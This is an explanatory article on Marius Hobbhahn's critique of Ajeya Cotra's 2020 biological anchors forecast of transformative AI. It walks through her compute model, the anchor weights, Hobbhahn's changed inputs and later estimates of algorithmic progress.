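# Marius Hobbhahn's critique of the biological anchors forecast of AI timelines

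## The 2020 forecast and the changes Hobbhahn made to it

Marius Hobbhahn is a machine learning researcher who in 2023 co-founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In late 2022 he published *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a critique of the best-known quantitative forecast of when AI could transform the economy. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made that forecast in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using quantities from biology ("anchors") as guides, and then estimated when a developer could pay for it. Her median estimate was about 2052. Hobbhahn kept her model, replaced the inputs he thought too conservative, and got a median of about 2036.

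Hobbhahn opens by saying that the post "would have been" a submission to the FTX AI worldview prize. The Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had offered money for arguments that changed its views on AI. The fund collapsed when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Hobbhahn published the post anyway, no later than 15 December, when another forum post linked to it.

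Hobbhahn denies gathering only the objections that pointed one way, though his title might suggest it. He collected his disagreements first and ran the model afterwards, and he says he would have argued for longer timelines if they had led there. One of the disagreements, on hardware, does push the date back. He picked Cotra's model because it was the one people referred to. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, had called it the forecast he found most informative, though he considered its many assumptions a weakness.

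### From a brain to a training run

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI with an economic and social effect comparable to the industrial revolution. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Cotra described this as a tenfold increase in growth, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Her model estimates only when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it. TAI could come sooner, through a collection of specialised systems, or later, if developers had the computation but lacked suitable data or training environments.

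The unit of computation is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOP/s means FLOP per second. Cotra writes the amounts as powers of ten, so 1e15 is a one followed by fifteen zeros. Each factor of ten is an order of magnitude. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

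Cotra starts by estimating the brain's computation at 1e15 FLOP/s, a figure from her colleague Joe Carlsmith. As she explained to Filan, the estimate is based on a synapse firing about once a second, with each firing doing the work of one to ten FLOP. The brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the usual objection, that a lot of hidden computation may go on inside neurons, would change the total much only if each neuron did more than a thousand times the work of a synapse. Cotra still considers the figure uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude.

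She then assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 1e16 FLOP/s. Human-made devices tend to be worse than their natural counterparts (her example is cameras and eyes), and she guessed that 2020 machine learning was a couple of orders of magnitude behind the brain. She subtracted one order of magnitude because a model could transform the economy without doing everything a person can.

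Running a model costs far less than training it. For most of her anchors Cotra gets from one to the other with a formula:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time it needs to process what a person processes in one second. P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. KP^α is the number of training examples the model needs. Cotra fitted this term to existing neural networks and got an α of about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs roughly six times the examples. H is the horizon length, the average time a model must act or think before it gets feedback on its performance from one training example.

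In one example, Cotra applies the formula to a model somewhere between a bee and a mouse in computing power, with 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 billion parameters, that is trained to pick up unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. If each example lasts a subjective hour, the training run would take about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. Cotra was not surprised that nobody had trained such a model.

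Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon length. A training example can be a single word for a model that predicts text, or a ten-minute game for one that plays StarCraft. For an animal under natural selection, it is a whole life, with reproduction as the only feedback. Cotra thought TAI might need a horizon near the long end, because it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Ordinary training methods learn very inefficiently, so developers might have to train for the ability to learn itself, which evolution selected for in people over generations lasting years. She also listed ways to shorten the horizon: human feedback can stand in for distant results, long reasoning can be broken into short steps, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. Because she was so unsure, she split the neural network approach into three anchors.

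### The six anchors

| Anchor | What it takes as its guide | Median training requirement with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 1e28 FLOP |
| Short horizon neural network | A network of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 FLOP |
| Genome | A network that size with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and feedback after 1 to 32 years | 3e33 FLOP |
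| Medium horizon neural network | As for the short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3e34 FLOP |
| Long horizon neural network | As for the short horizon, with feedback after 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1e38 FLOP |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 FLOP |

Cotra did not use the formula for the lifetime and evolution anchors. For the lifetime anchor, she started with the 1e24 FLOP that a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs in a billion seconds. She raised this by about three orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, partly because babies are born with knowledge that a network has to learn and partly because existing systems already needed far more experience than a human life contains. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied about 1e16 seconds of animal history by 1e25 FLOP per second, assuming that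 the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm.

She also adjusted every distribution to give no probability to requirements below 1e23 FLOP and less probability to those between 1e23 and 1e27. DeepMind's StarCraft system AlphaStar had used about 1e23 FLOP at a cost of around $1 million, and some company would presumably have built TAI already if that were enough. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, which moved its median from 1e27 to 1e28, and about 10% of the short horizon anchor's.

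Cotra told Filan that the weights were the most subjective part of the forecast and that nearly all the criticism she had received was about them. She gave the medium horizon the most weight, 30%, because she expected the shortcuts to reduce a horizon of months to hours or days. She gave the short horizon 20%, influenced by researchers who thought that learning to predict what comes next would make up most of the cost of training. The long horizon, her "naive" default, assumes no shortcuts and got 15%. The lifetime anchor got only 5% because no existing system learned nearly as efficiently as a child. She gave the genome anchor 10%, doubting it because it calls for a network that does millions of operations per parameter, while ordinary ones do 1 to 100. It also implied that the video game learner could be built for two or three million dollars, and nobody had built one. The evolution anchor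 also got 10%.

That adds up to 90%. Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that even evolution's 1e41 FLOP would not be enough with 2020 methods, perhaps because the training algorithms would get stuck. She could see a case for 25% but not for 50%. Machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. The whole AlphaStar training run used less computation than evolution did in a second. Natural selection also looks like a wasteful search method, with larger populations than it needs and very noisy signals of fitness. And a run of 1e41 FLOP is so far beyond anything affordable that even experts who were pessimistic about machine learning had mostly never considered whether it would work. If 1e41 FLOP was not enough, she assumed there would be no TAI this century.

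As a check, Cotra weighted all the anchors equally. She told Filan that this barely changed the median but changed the probability of TAI within five or ten years a good deal.

### From a requirement to a date

The result so far is a probability distribution, spanning about 22 orders of magnitude, for the computation needed with 2020 algorithms. Cotra then accounted for algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. She assumed the requirement would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, until the total reduction reached a set limit.

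The other side of the comparison is how much computation a developer can buy. According to a 2022 step-by-step summary of the report by the research group Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

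Hadshar collects Cotra's reasons for that spending path in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The leading companies held $50 to $100 billion in cash, had market values about ten times as large, and could perhaps borrow up to half that value. By 2040, one of them might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to build TAI, including about $100 billion on the final training run. Cotra based the 1% ceiling on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

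A rough calculation shows how these inputs lead to the middle of the century. Cotra's figure for 2020 was about 1e17 FLOP per dollar, and falling prices bring that to about 4e20 by 2050. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts the spending ceiling at $233 billion for 2021, which economic growth of 3% a year would raise to around $550 billion by 2050. At the 2050 price, that buys about 2e32 FLOP. The medium horizon requirement starts at 3e34, but Cotra allowed for better algorithms to cut it by a factor of up to 1,000, to 3e31, which is within the budget. The long horizon requirement could fall to 1e34 at best, which is still above the budget. The four anchors with medians below the long horizon's carry 65% of the probability, but some of that also lies above the budget, so the total probability within it is near one half.

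According to Epoch AI, the full model put the probability at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052, and it reached 90% only after 2100. Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, summarises the 2020 result as roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By August 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040. Hobbhahn critiqued the 2020 report but thought his objections still applied to her newer view.

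### Hobbhahn's inputs and outputs

Hobbhahn tried to change as few parameters as he could. He ran the model with an "aggressive" and a "best guess" set of inputs, and added an "independent impression" for his personal view.

| | Cotra 2020 | Aggressive | Best guess | Independent impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time, algorithmic progress (years) | 2–3.5 | 1–1.3 | 1.3–1.6 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Halving time, price of computation (years) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
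| Median size of model relative to the brain (orders of magnitude) | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Short horizon anchor | 20% | 40% | 24% | 30% |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium horizon anchor | 30% | 20% | 35% | 31% |
| Long horizon anchor | 15% | 10% | 17% | 13% |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% chance by | ~2032 | before 2025 | ~2025 | ~2028 |
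| 50% chance by | ~2052 | ~2032 | ~2036 | ~2041 |
| 75% chance by | ~2085 | ~2038 | ~2052 | ~2058 |

The halving times set how fast the computation requirement falls and how fast the amount of computation a dollar buys grows. Hobbhahn's best guess is that algorithms improve considerably faster than Cotra assumed and hardware slightly more slowly.

Model size, the F in the training formula, is given in orders of magnitude relative to the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s. Cotra's +1 means a model ten times the size of the brain, while Hobbhahn's best guess of −0.5 means one about a third the size, because he thinks brains learn under constraints that machines don't have. The two sizes differ by a factor of about 30, but the effect on training is much larger because a smaller network also has fewer parameters and so needs fewer examples. Cotra estimated that changing model size by one order of magnitude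 changes training computation by about two. By that estimate, Hobbhahn's change reduces the training computation for the three neural network anchors by a factor of several hundred to a thousand.

In his best guess, Hobbhahn moved 16 percentage points from the evolution and genome anchors, both of which he found implausible, to the other four. The three anchors that require the least training compute (lifetime, short horizon and genome) still hold 35% of the weight between them, as in Cotra's original, because the cut to the genome anchor offset the increases to the other two. Only the aggressive column shifts the weight decisively towards anchors that require little compute, with 56% on the lifetime and short horizon anchors alone.

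The weights on the six anchors sum to 90% in every column. Hobbhahn kept the 10% that Cotra reserved for the possibility that all six anchors fail, even in the aggressive case.

Hobbhahn advises readers to ignore the weights in the independent impression column and look only at the resulting dates, because he adjusted the weights until the distribution also reflected things the model leaves out, such as wars, pandemics and economic crises. He also wanted a wider spread because he thought the model was overconfident in treating each halving time as a single known number. He acknowledged that he might have misunderstood the report or changed Cotra's code incorrectly. In December 2023 he added a note that even the aggressive column now seemed too slow to him, and that his median was now 2030 or earlier.

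All of these years mark when some developer could afford the training run. Hobbhahn guessed that it would take another zero to four years to engineer and train the model and for it to transform the economy. His best guess therefore puts the median date for that transformation between 2036 and 2040. He expected AI to become dangerous earlier, since doing severe damage is easier than transforming an economy. He put about 15% on TAI being affordable before 2025 in the short-timeline scenario, where one more order of magnitude of scaling and some engineering would be enough. The absence of TAI by 2025 is weak evidence against this estimate, because a developer could have had the money for the run without knowing that it would work.

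## How much computation transformative AI would need

Several of Hobbhahn's disagreements lower the estimate of how much computation training TAI would take. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* covers each in a few sentences, with details in a separate document. The most important is his cut in model size, from ten times the size of a brain to about a third.

### Whether brains are larger than they need to be

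A person learns from one stream of experience for a few decades, while a developer can train many copies of a network in parallel on far more text than anyone could read. GPT-3's training text came to 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which Cotra equates to about 3,000 years of reading. Hobbhahn infers that human brains grew large to make up for a shortage of data, and that people could manage with smaller brains if they had more data.

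Hobbhahn also points out that brains have to limit their energy use and machines don't. This could weaken his case for a smaller model, because an organ that uses a lot of energy shouldn't grow larger than necessary. He concedes that brains might already be very efficient for this reason, so his case depends mostly on data.

Cotra assumed a network larger than a brain, partly because of a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers. He found that human technologies tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, a pattern that a network smaller than a brain would have to break. But her model already gives the machine far more data than a person gets. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update puts her median requirement at 22 trillion training examples. Even if each lasts only a second, that is more than 20,000 times the billion seconds she counts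 from birth to age 32. Hobbhahn's smaller network would need about 1.4 trillion examples by the same formula, which is still over 1,000 times as much experience as a person has by that age. Cotra's forecast gives the machine this advantage in data and also makes it ten times the size of a brain. That is reasonable only if the training algorithms of 2020 were very poor at turning experience into ability, which she believed.

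The effect of the change follows from her training formula, F × H × KP^0.8. For the neural network anchors, Cotra set the number of parameters P at about a thirtieth of F, the computation per subjective second, so the two shrink together and training computation varies as F to the power 1.8. Hobbhahn's cut of 1.5 orders of magnitude therefore reduces it by a factor of

$$10^{1.5 \times 1.8} = 10^{2.7} \approx 500$$

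| Anchor | Cotra's median (FLOP) | With Hobbhahn's model size (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 2e28 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 6e31 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 1e32 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 2e35 |

The genome anchor falls only about 30-fold, because its number of parameters comes from the genome and stays the same. It starts a factor of ten below the medium horizon anchor and ends up slightly above it. The short horizon anchor drops almost to the lifetime anchor's 1e28, which doesn't depend on model size.

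Another commenter on Cotra's update thinks the brain is probably close to the practical limit of what a learner can get out of a given amount of computation. The commenter estimates that a brain performs about 1e23 FLOP in thirty years, assuming 1e14 FLOP/s. GPT-3 took 3e23 FLOP to train, and the commenter guesses that it matched at best a tenth of the brain, the part that handles language. That would make the brain about 30 times as efficient as 2020 methods, or about three times as efficient if the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, as Cotra assumes.

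The same commenter argues more convincingly that a large network learns faster from new data than a small one, even when the small one has trained long enough to match the large one's performance. If TAI has to learn new skills on the job, as Cotra assumed in 2020, extra training data can't fully substitute for size.

### Chinchilla

In 2022, DeepMind researchers studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more training text. Their work, known as Chinchilla after its language model, showed that data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra's exponent of 0.8 relied heavily on an earlier result that favoured larger networks.

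Raising the exponent that relates data to parameters from 0.8 to 1 increases the compute requirement in Cotra's model, because she fixes the size of the network first and then works out how much data it needs. For an extrapolation from networks of about 1e11 parameters, roughly GPT-3's size, to her 3e14, the higher exponent means about five times as much data. Hobbhahn's network would have about 1e13 parameters, so the same change would multiply its data requirement by only 2.5. The higher exponent raises both compute requirements, but it also means that his smaller model size reduces compute by a factor of 1,000 instead of 500.

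Some commenters on Cotra's update thought Chinchilla should lower her estimate of the computation needed, not raise it. They argued that developers can still train networks the old way, so discovering a better way can only reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Chinchilla raises the estimate if TAI requires a network of a certain size with the best amount of training for that size, but lowers it if TAI requires a certain level of performance. The second assumption seems more natural, since a transformative model doesn't need a particular number of parameters, but it also removes much of the reason for basing the estimate on the brain.

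Another commenter used the result to make Hobbhahn's argument about data. An animal can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, and both are close to impossible. Brains may therefore be much larger than is optimal for a learner with plentiful data. This is the best support for the argument, because it starts from a measured trade-off between size and data. However, the measurement covers one kind of network predicting internet text. Nobody has measured the trade-off for learners like people, who choose what to learn from, follow a curriculum, and outperformed the language models of the time after the equivalent of a few billion tokens.

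The starting figure is also much less certain than the adjustment. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) notes that the estimates of the brain's computation in Carlsmith's report range from 1e12 to 7e21 FLOP/s. Hobbhahn has a good reason to go lower than Cotra, but his argument gives no reason to choose a third of the brain's computation over, say, one and a half times as much as the brain's.

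### The evolution and genome anchors

Hobbhahn cut the weight on the evolution anchor from 10% to 3% because gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms. Developers can also build in human knowledge, which lets them skip large parts of the search that evolution went through.

Cotra agreed that developers could improve on natural selection, but she left the evolution anchor's median at 1e41 FLOP. Lowering it by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long horizon anchor, which seemed strange to her because the evolution anchor represents the case where training algorithms turn out to be worse than gradient descent. She also suspected that her estimate was too low because it ignored the precursors of neurons. Hobbhahn's objection makes 1e41 hard to defend as a best guess, but the figure is still usable as a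 rough ceiling, and a 3% weight is enough to keep it in the model.

Most other critics of the anchor think it is too low. Ahuja and Schmidt collected their arguments:

- Evolution needed an environment as well as brains. The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested adding the cost of simulating one. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft, or for a model of the atmosphere, over a billion years would add between 5e27 and 4e29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 1e41.
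- A blogger called Meandering Moose wanted to simulate every molecule, which raises the total to at least 1e60.
- Evolution may have been lucky. People could only ever find themselves on a planet where it did produce intelligence, so its success here says little about how hard the task is. Ege Erdil, another forecaster, put the correction at up to six orders of magnitude. He also gave a reason for making none: the relevant abilities appeared within the last 10 million years, which is too recent for them to be one of a few very unlikely steps spread evenly over the history of life.

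Ahuja and Schmidt's estimate starts from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. They convert it to FLOP at the efficiency of a human body or a human brain, because they think the average joule of sunlight does less computation than that. Their upper bounds are 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure, and their best guesses are 2e37 and 9e37, at least three orders of magnitude below it. But the steps they describe don't produce these totals. Converting 4e24 joules a year for a billion years at the efficiency of a 20-watt brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s gives about 2e47 FLOP. Other reductions have to account for the six orders of magnitude between that and their upper bounds, so the closeness of those bounds to Cotra's figure isn't much of a check on it.

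They also doubt that FLOP is a sensible unit for measuring what evolution did. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP to train. By Cotra's calculation, the nervous systems of past animals, mostly tiny worms, performed that much computation in about two seconds. Evolution produced nothing like GPT-4 in two seconds, which supports Hobbhahn's view that gradient descent is far more efficient than evolution.

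Hobbhahn cut the genome anchor's weight from 10% to 1%, objecting that bytes in a genome don't translate into parameters in a network. Cotra shared this doubt about one version of the anchor, in which researchers design a network with only 750 million parameters. They would need something like the process by which a compact genome gives rise to a large brain, and she saw little evidence that gradient descent could search for a good "genome" even if they had it. She found another version more plausible, in which the network is ordinary and the genome only indicates how much of its learning depends on feedback that arrives after years. Hobbhahn's objection is weaker against that version, since it doesn't require anyone to build a genome-like network. Cotra's other doubt applies to both versions: nobody had built a system that learns video games with as little computation as the anchor implies.

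These two disputes have little effect on the median date. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, observed in February 2026 that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel each other out. Keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimate. The change in model size doesn't cancel out, because it moves all three neural network anchors in the same direction.

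### Whether existing amounts of computation could be enough

Hobbhahn also called Cotra's discount on low amounts of computation "too radical". He thought that a model like "GPT-5 or Gato 3" could be transformative, though he didn't consider this the likeliest outcome. (Gato was a 2022 DeepMind network that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm.)

The discount has little effect in Cotra's own model, where it removed about 3.5 percentage points of probability in total. It matters more with Hobbhahn's smaller network, which brings the median of the short horizon anchor to within about one order of magnitude of the discounted range.

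The discount shrinks steadily between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, so a little over half of the original probability remains at 2e25 FLOP, the compute used to train GPT-4. That now looks too high. GPT-4 came out in 2023, after three more years of algorithmic progress, and did not transform the economy, so a training run of that size with 2020 algorithms would almost certainly not have done so either.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and wasn't transformative, but it is a weaker test of Hobbhahn's claim than its name suggests. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), an assessment by an AI safety non-profit, infers that GPT-5 probably did not use a substantially better pretrained model (the network that results from learning to predict text). OpenAI seems to have expected more from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. GPT-5 is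 therefore weak evidence of what another order of magnitude of pretraining would have done. The assessment also estimated that models would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years, based on the length of tasks they could complete, which was doubling about every 170 days. It suggested that automation might begin to speed up AI research substantially at that point.

Models improved faster than that assessment had led readers to expect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that models can often complete very large software engineering tasks when the results are easy to check. Its author had expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be faster. This makes short timelines more plausible, but it doesn't show that Cotra's discount was wrong, because the discount applies to 2020 algorithms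 and these models used much better ones.

### Cotra's revision of 2022

A few months before Hobbhahn's post, Cotra also lowered her estimate of the computation required, when she moved her median to 2040. She now gave TAI a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main change was to what a model would have to do; she did not argue that brains are oversized. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough for models to automate most of machine learning research and engineering, because they could then build the AI scientists. If the field needed ten more years to create an AI scientist, and these models made the work ten times faster, it would take one year.

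Automating one field should take a smaller model and a shorter horizon than automating all of them. Cotra had expected long horizons mainly because TAI must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and she had seen little evidence that training this ability had come to require less compute. But a model that writes machine learning code might not need that ability, because it has a huge amount of code to train on, and code records most of the thinking that went into it.

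She therefore added a "GPT-N" anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Such a model gets feedback after about one subjective second, compared with a typical 32 seconds for the short horizon anchor, so training it takes about 30 times less computation. She also found that she had understated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. Correcting this makes any given amount of computation affordable sooner, but doesn't change how much is needed.

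One commenter objected that her lower bar works only if researchers' labour is the main limit on AI progress. Experiments also need computation, and much of the benchmark progress that had impressed her came from simple techniques applied at enormous scale. If computation is the main limit, automating the researchers would speed up progress much less than tenfold.

Cotra's horizon is how long a model works in training before it gets feedback. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, uses the time a task takes a person. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites METR results showing that by February 2026 models had mastered most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through those that take hours, and were close to those that take a day. He concludes that the "seconds" anchor is ruled out. The results do show that competence at tasks lasting seconds isn't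 enough for TAI, but they don't show how long the feedback interval has to be. A model that gets feedback every second might still learn to do work that lasts a day, and this kind of carry-over is one of the shortcuts Cotra listed in 2020.

Models have done well at writing software that is easy to check. This fits Cotra's revised picture better than her original one, because software is the field she expected AI to automate early. It is less clear that training with very short feedback loops will be enough, because OpenAI appears to have shifted towards reinforcement learning, where the reward may come only at the end of a long task. A reader noted in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that none of Cotra's 2022 changes was a straightforward increase in the rate of algorithmic progress.

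## How fast algorithms and hardware improve

Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other three main inputs to her model, and she wrote that she had done "very little research" into it. Hobbhahn thought she had set the rate too low. Most later measurements are higher than either of their estimates, though researchers disagree about what they capture.

### The two estimates

Cotra's main source, as Astral Codex Ten quotes her, was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They took six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the oldest of them. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, and across the six, the computation needed halved about every 16 months. The time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had fallen at a similar rate, halving every 13 months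 over 21 years. Christiano told her that an older survey of six fields suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months.

Cotra slowed the rate to a halving every 2 to 3.5 years. Researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but they can't do that for TAI until someone has trained it, so any savings have to carry over from work on image classifiers or language models. TAI might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to choose a different figure.

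In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn gave three reasons to expect faster improvement. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, seemed to improve faster than vision models. Cotra's estimate also left out what he called "software for hardware": specialised chips, compilers, and programming libraries such as PyTorch. Finally, AI was starting to help with AI research.

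His best guess, 1.3 to 1.6 years (16 to 19 months), is roughly what Hernandez and Brown measured, so in effect he only removed Cotra's adjustment. This correction is small, given that he has three reasons to expect faster progress than the image classifiers showed.

The "software for hardware" argument is also weaker than it looks. A compiler that keeps a chip busier makes each FLOP cheaper, but it doesn't reduce the number of FLOPs that training takes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 forum post whose author disclaims any expertise in the subject, argues that such savings are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Much of the work also goes into preventing chips from becoming less busy as training runs grow. Counting that work as algorithmic progress and then multiplying by the growth in computation risks counting it twice.

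### What the limits do

Cotra also limited how much algorithms could ever improve on their 2020 level. The last two columns of this table show when progress would reach each limit if the compute requirement halved at a constant rate from 2020. The first of these columns uses Cotra's halving time, and the second uses 1.45 years, the middle of Hobbhahn's range.

| Anchor | Cotra's halving time (years) | Limit on total reduction | Limit reached at Cotra's rate | Limit reached at Hobbhahn's rate |
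|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 | 100-fold | 2043 | 2030 |
| Short horizon | 3 | 100-fold | 2040 | 2030 |
| Genome | 3 | 1,000-fold | 2050 | 2034 |
| Medium horizon | 2 | 1,000-fold | 2040 | 2034 |
| Long horizon | 2 | 10,000-fold | 2047 | 2039 |
| Evolution | 2 | 100,000-fold | 2053 | 2044 |

At Hobbhahn's rate, a 100-fold reduction (6.6 halvings) takes less than ten years, after which faster progress has no further effect. By 2036, the year of his median, Cotra's rate would cut the short horizon requirement about 40-fold and Hobbhahn's would cut it about 2,100-fold. If the 100-fold limit still applies, his requirement is only 2.5 times lower than hers instead of 52 times. For the medium horizon anchor, it is 4 times lower instead of 8 times. Both differences are much smaller than the 500-fold reduction from his change in model size.

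Hobbhahn doesn't mention the limits in the post. He lists the halving time among his main changes and adds that there were "some smaller changes", so it is unclear whether he raised the limits.

### Measurements since 2022

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known measurement for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted statistical models to data on 231 language models to separate the effect of a model's size and training data from the effect of its date. According to Epoch AI, where several of them worked, the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Hobbhahn's best guess is slower than even a 14-month halving time. The estimate covers only pretraining, and it is fragile because computation grew while algorithms improved, so their effects are hard to separate.

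Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then looked at families of models that shared the same algorithms and data, to see how much capability rises with computation alone, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data. On their scale, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computation, and by 0.297 a year with computation held fixed. The yearly saving is therefore

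$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, had enough data for this, and the results ranged from no saving to a 50-fold saving per year.

In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed estimates for Epoch AI. His best guess was a tenfold saving every year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is higher than most individual estimates because he included post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and doubted his own published work. His 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, and Parker Whitfill had argued that this could make the measured growth rate up to nine times too high. With updated data, the study's interval widened to 1.5- to 64-fold a year, which just includes Hobbhahn's best guess.

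A simpler method is to compare the training computation of equally capable models, but it can give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

| Estimate | Saving per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | 2 to 3.5 years |
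| Hobbhahn's best guess | 1.5- to 1.7-fold | 16 to 19 months |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 5 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 best guess | 10-fold | 4 months |

Scott Alexander explains Cotra's low figure by saying that matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, with little left to improve, while frontier models still had a lot of room to improve.

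### Whether the savings depend on scale

All of these estimates treat algorithmic progress as a saving in compute that grows with time. Ho's 2024 study implies a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that saving in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that much of the progress may depend on scale rather than time.

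They first removed modern components from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to predict text equally well. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs (the networks that transformers replaced), made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient. They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. They extrapolated the results to 1.3e22 FLOP, the trend for notable models in 2023, though GPT-3 had already used more than that in 2020. At that scale, the switch to transformers increases efficiency 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year (Epoch AI estimates 2.23-fold a year). The extrapolation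 spans five orders of magnitude and starts from networks with at most 29 million parameters, so the exact numbers are not very reliable.

The result matters for Cotra because her forecast starts from the algorithms of 2020, and GPT-3 was already a transformer. A developer who keeps scaling up the same transformer makes rapid progress when measured against an LSTM, but none when measured against the transformer of a few years earlier. Most of the 3,360-fold saving therefore can't reduce Cotra's compute requirement, which already assumes 2020 methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, excluding transformers and Chinchilla. That is about 30% a year, close to what Cotra assumed.

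However, this figure leaves out training data, which both the forum post and Ho's review consider a major source of progress. Developers now filter their data heavily and use large models to write training text for smaller ones. Two comparisons include these gains and also start from transformers:

- Nanochat, a recent small model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The forum post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a 100-fold saving and a halving time of about 13 months.
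- OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Ho works this out to a saving of 2- to 5-fold a year.

These comparisons are the most relevant to Cotra's model, and both give a faster rate than Hobbhahn's best guess, though well short of tenfold a year. Cotra's original worry about narrow benchmarks also applies here, because developers can collect good data for the kind of knowledge these tests cover but may find it much harder to do so for everything TAI has to learn.

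### AI that speeds up AI research

Hobbhahn's modest examples of AI helping its own development were faster matrix multiplication, automated prompt writing, and narrow systems that assist researchers. Both his forecast and Cotra's use a fixed halving time, so neither can represent progress that keeps accelerating.

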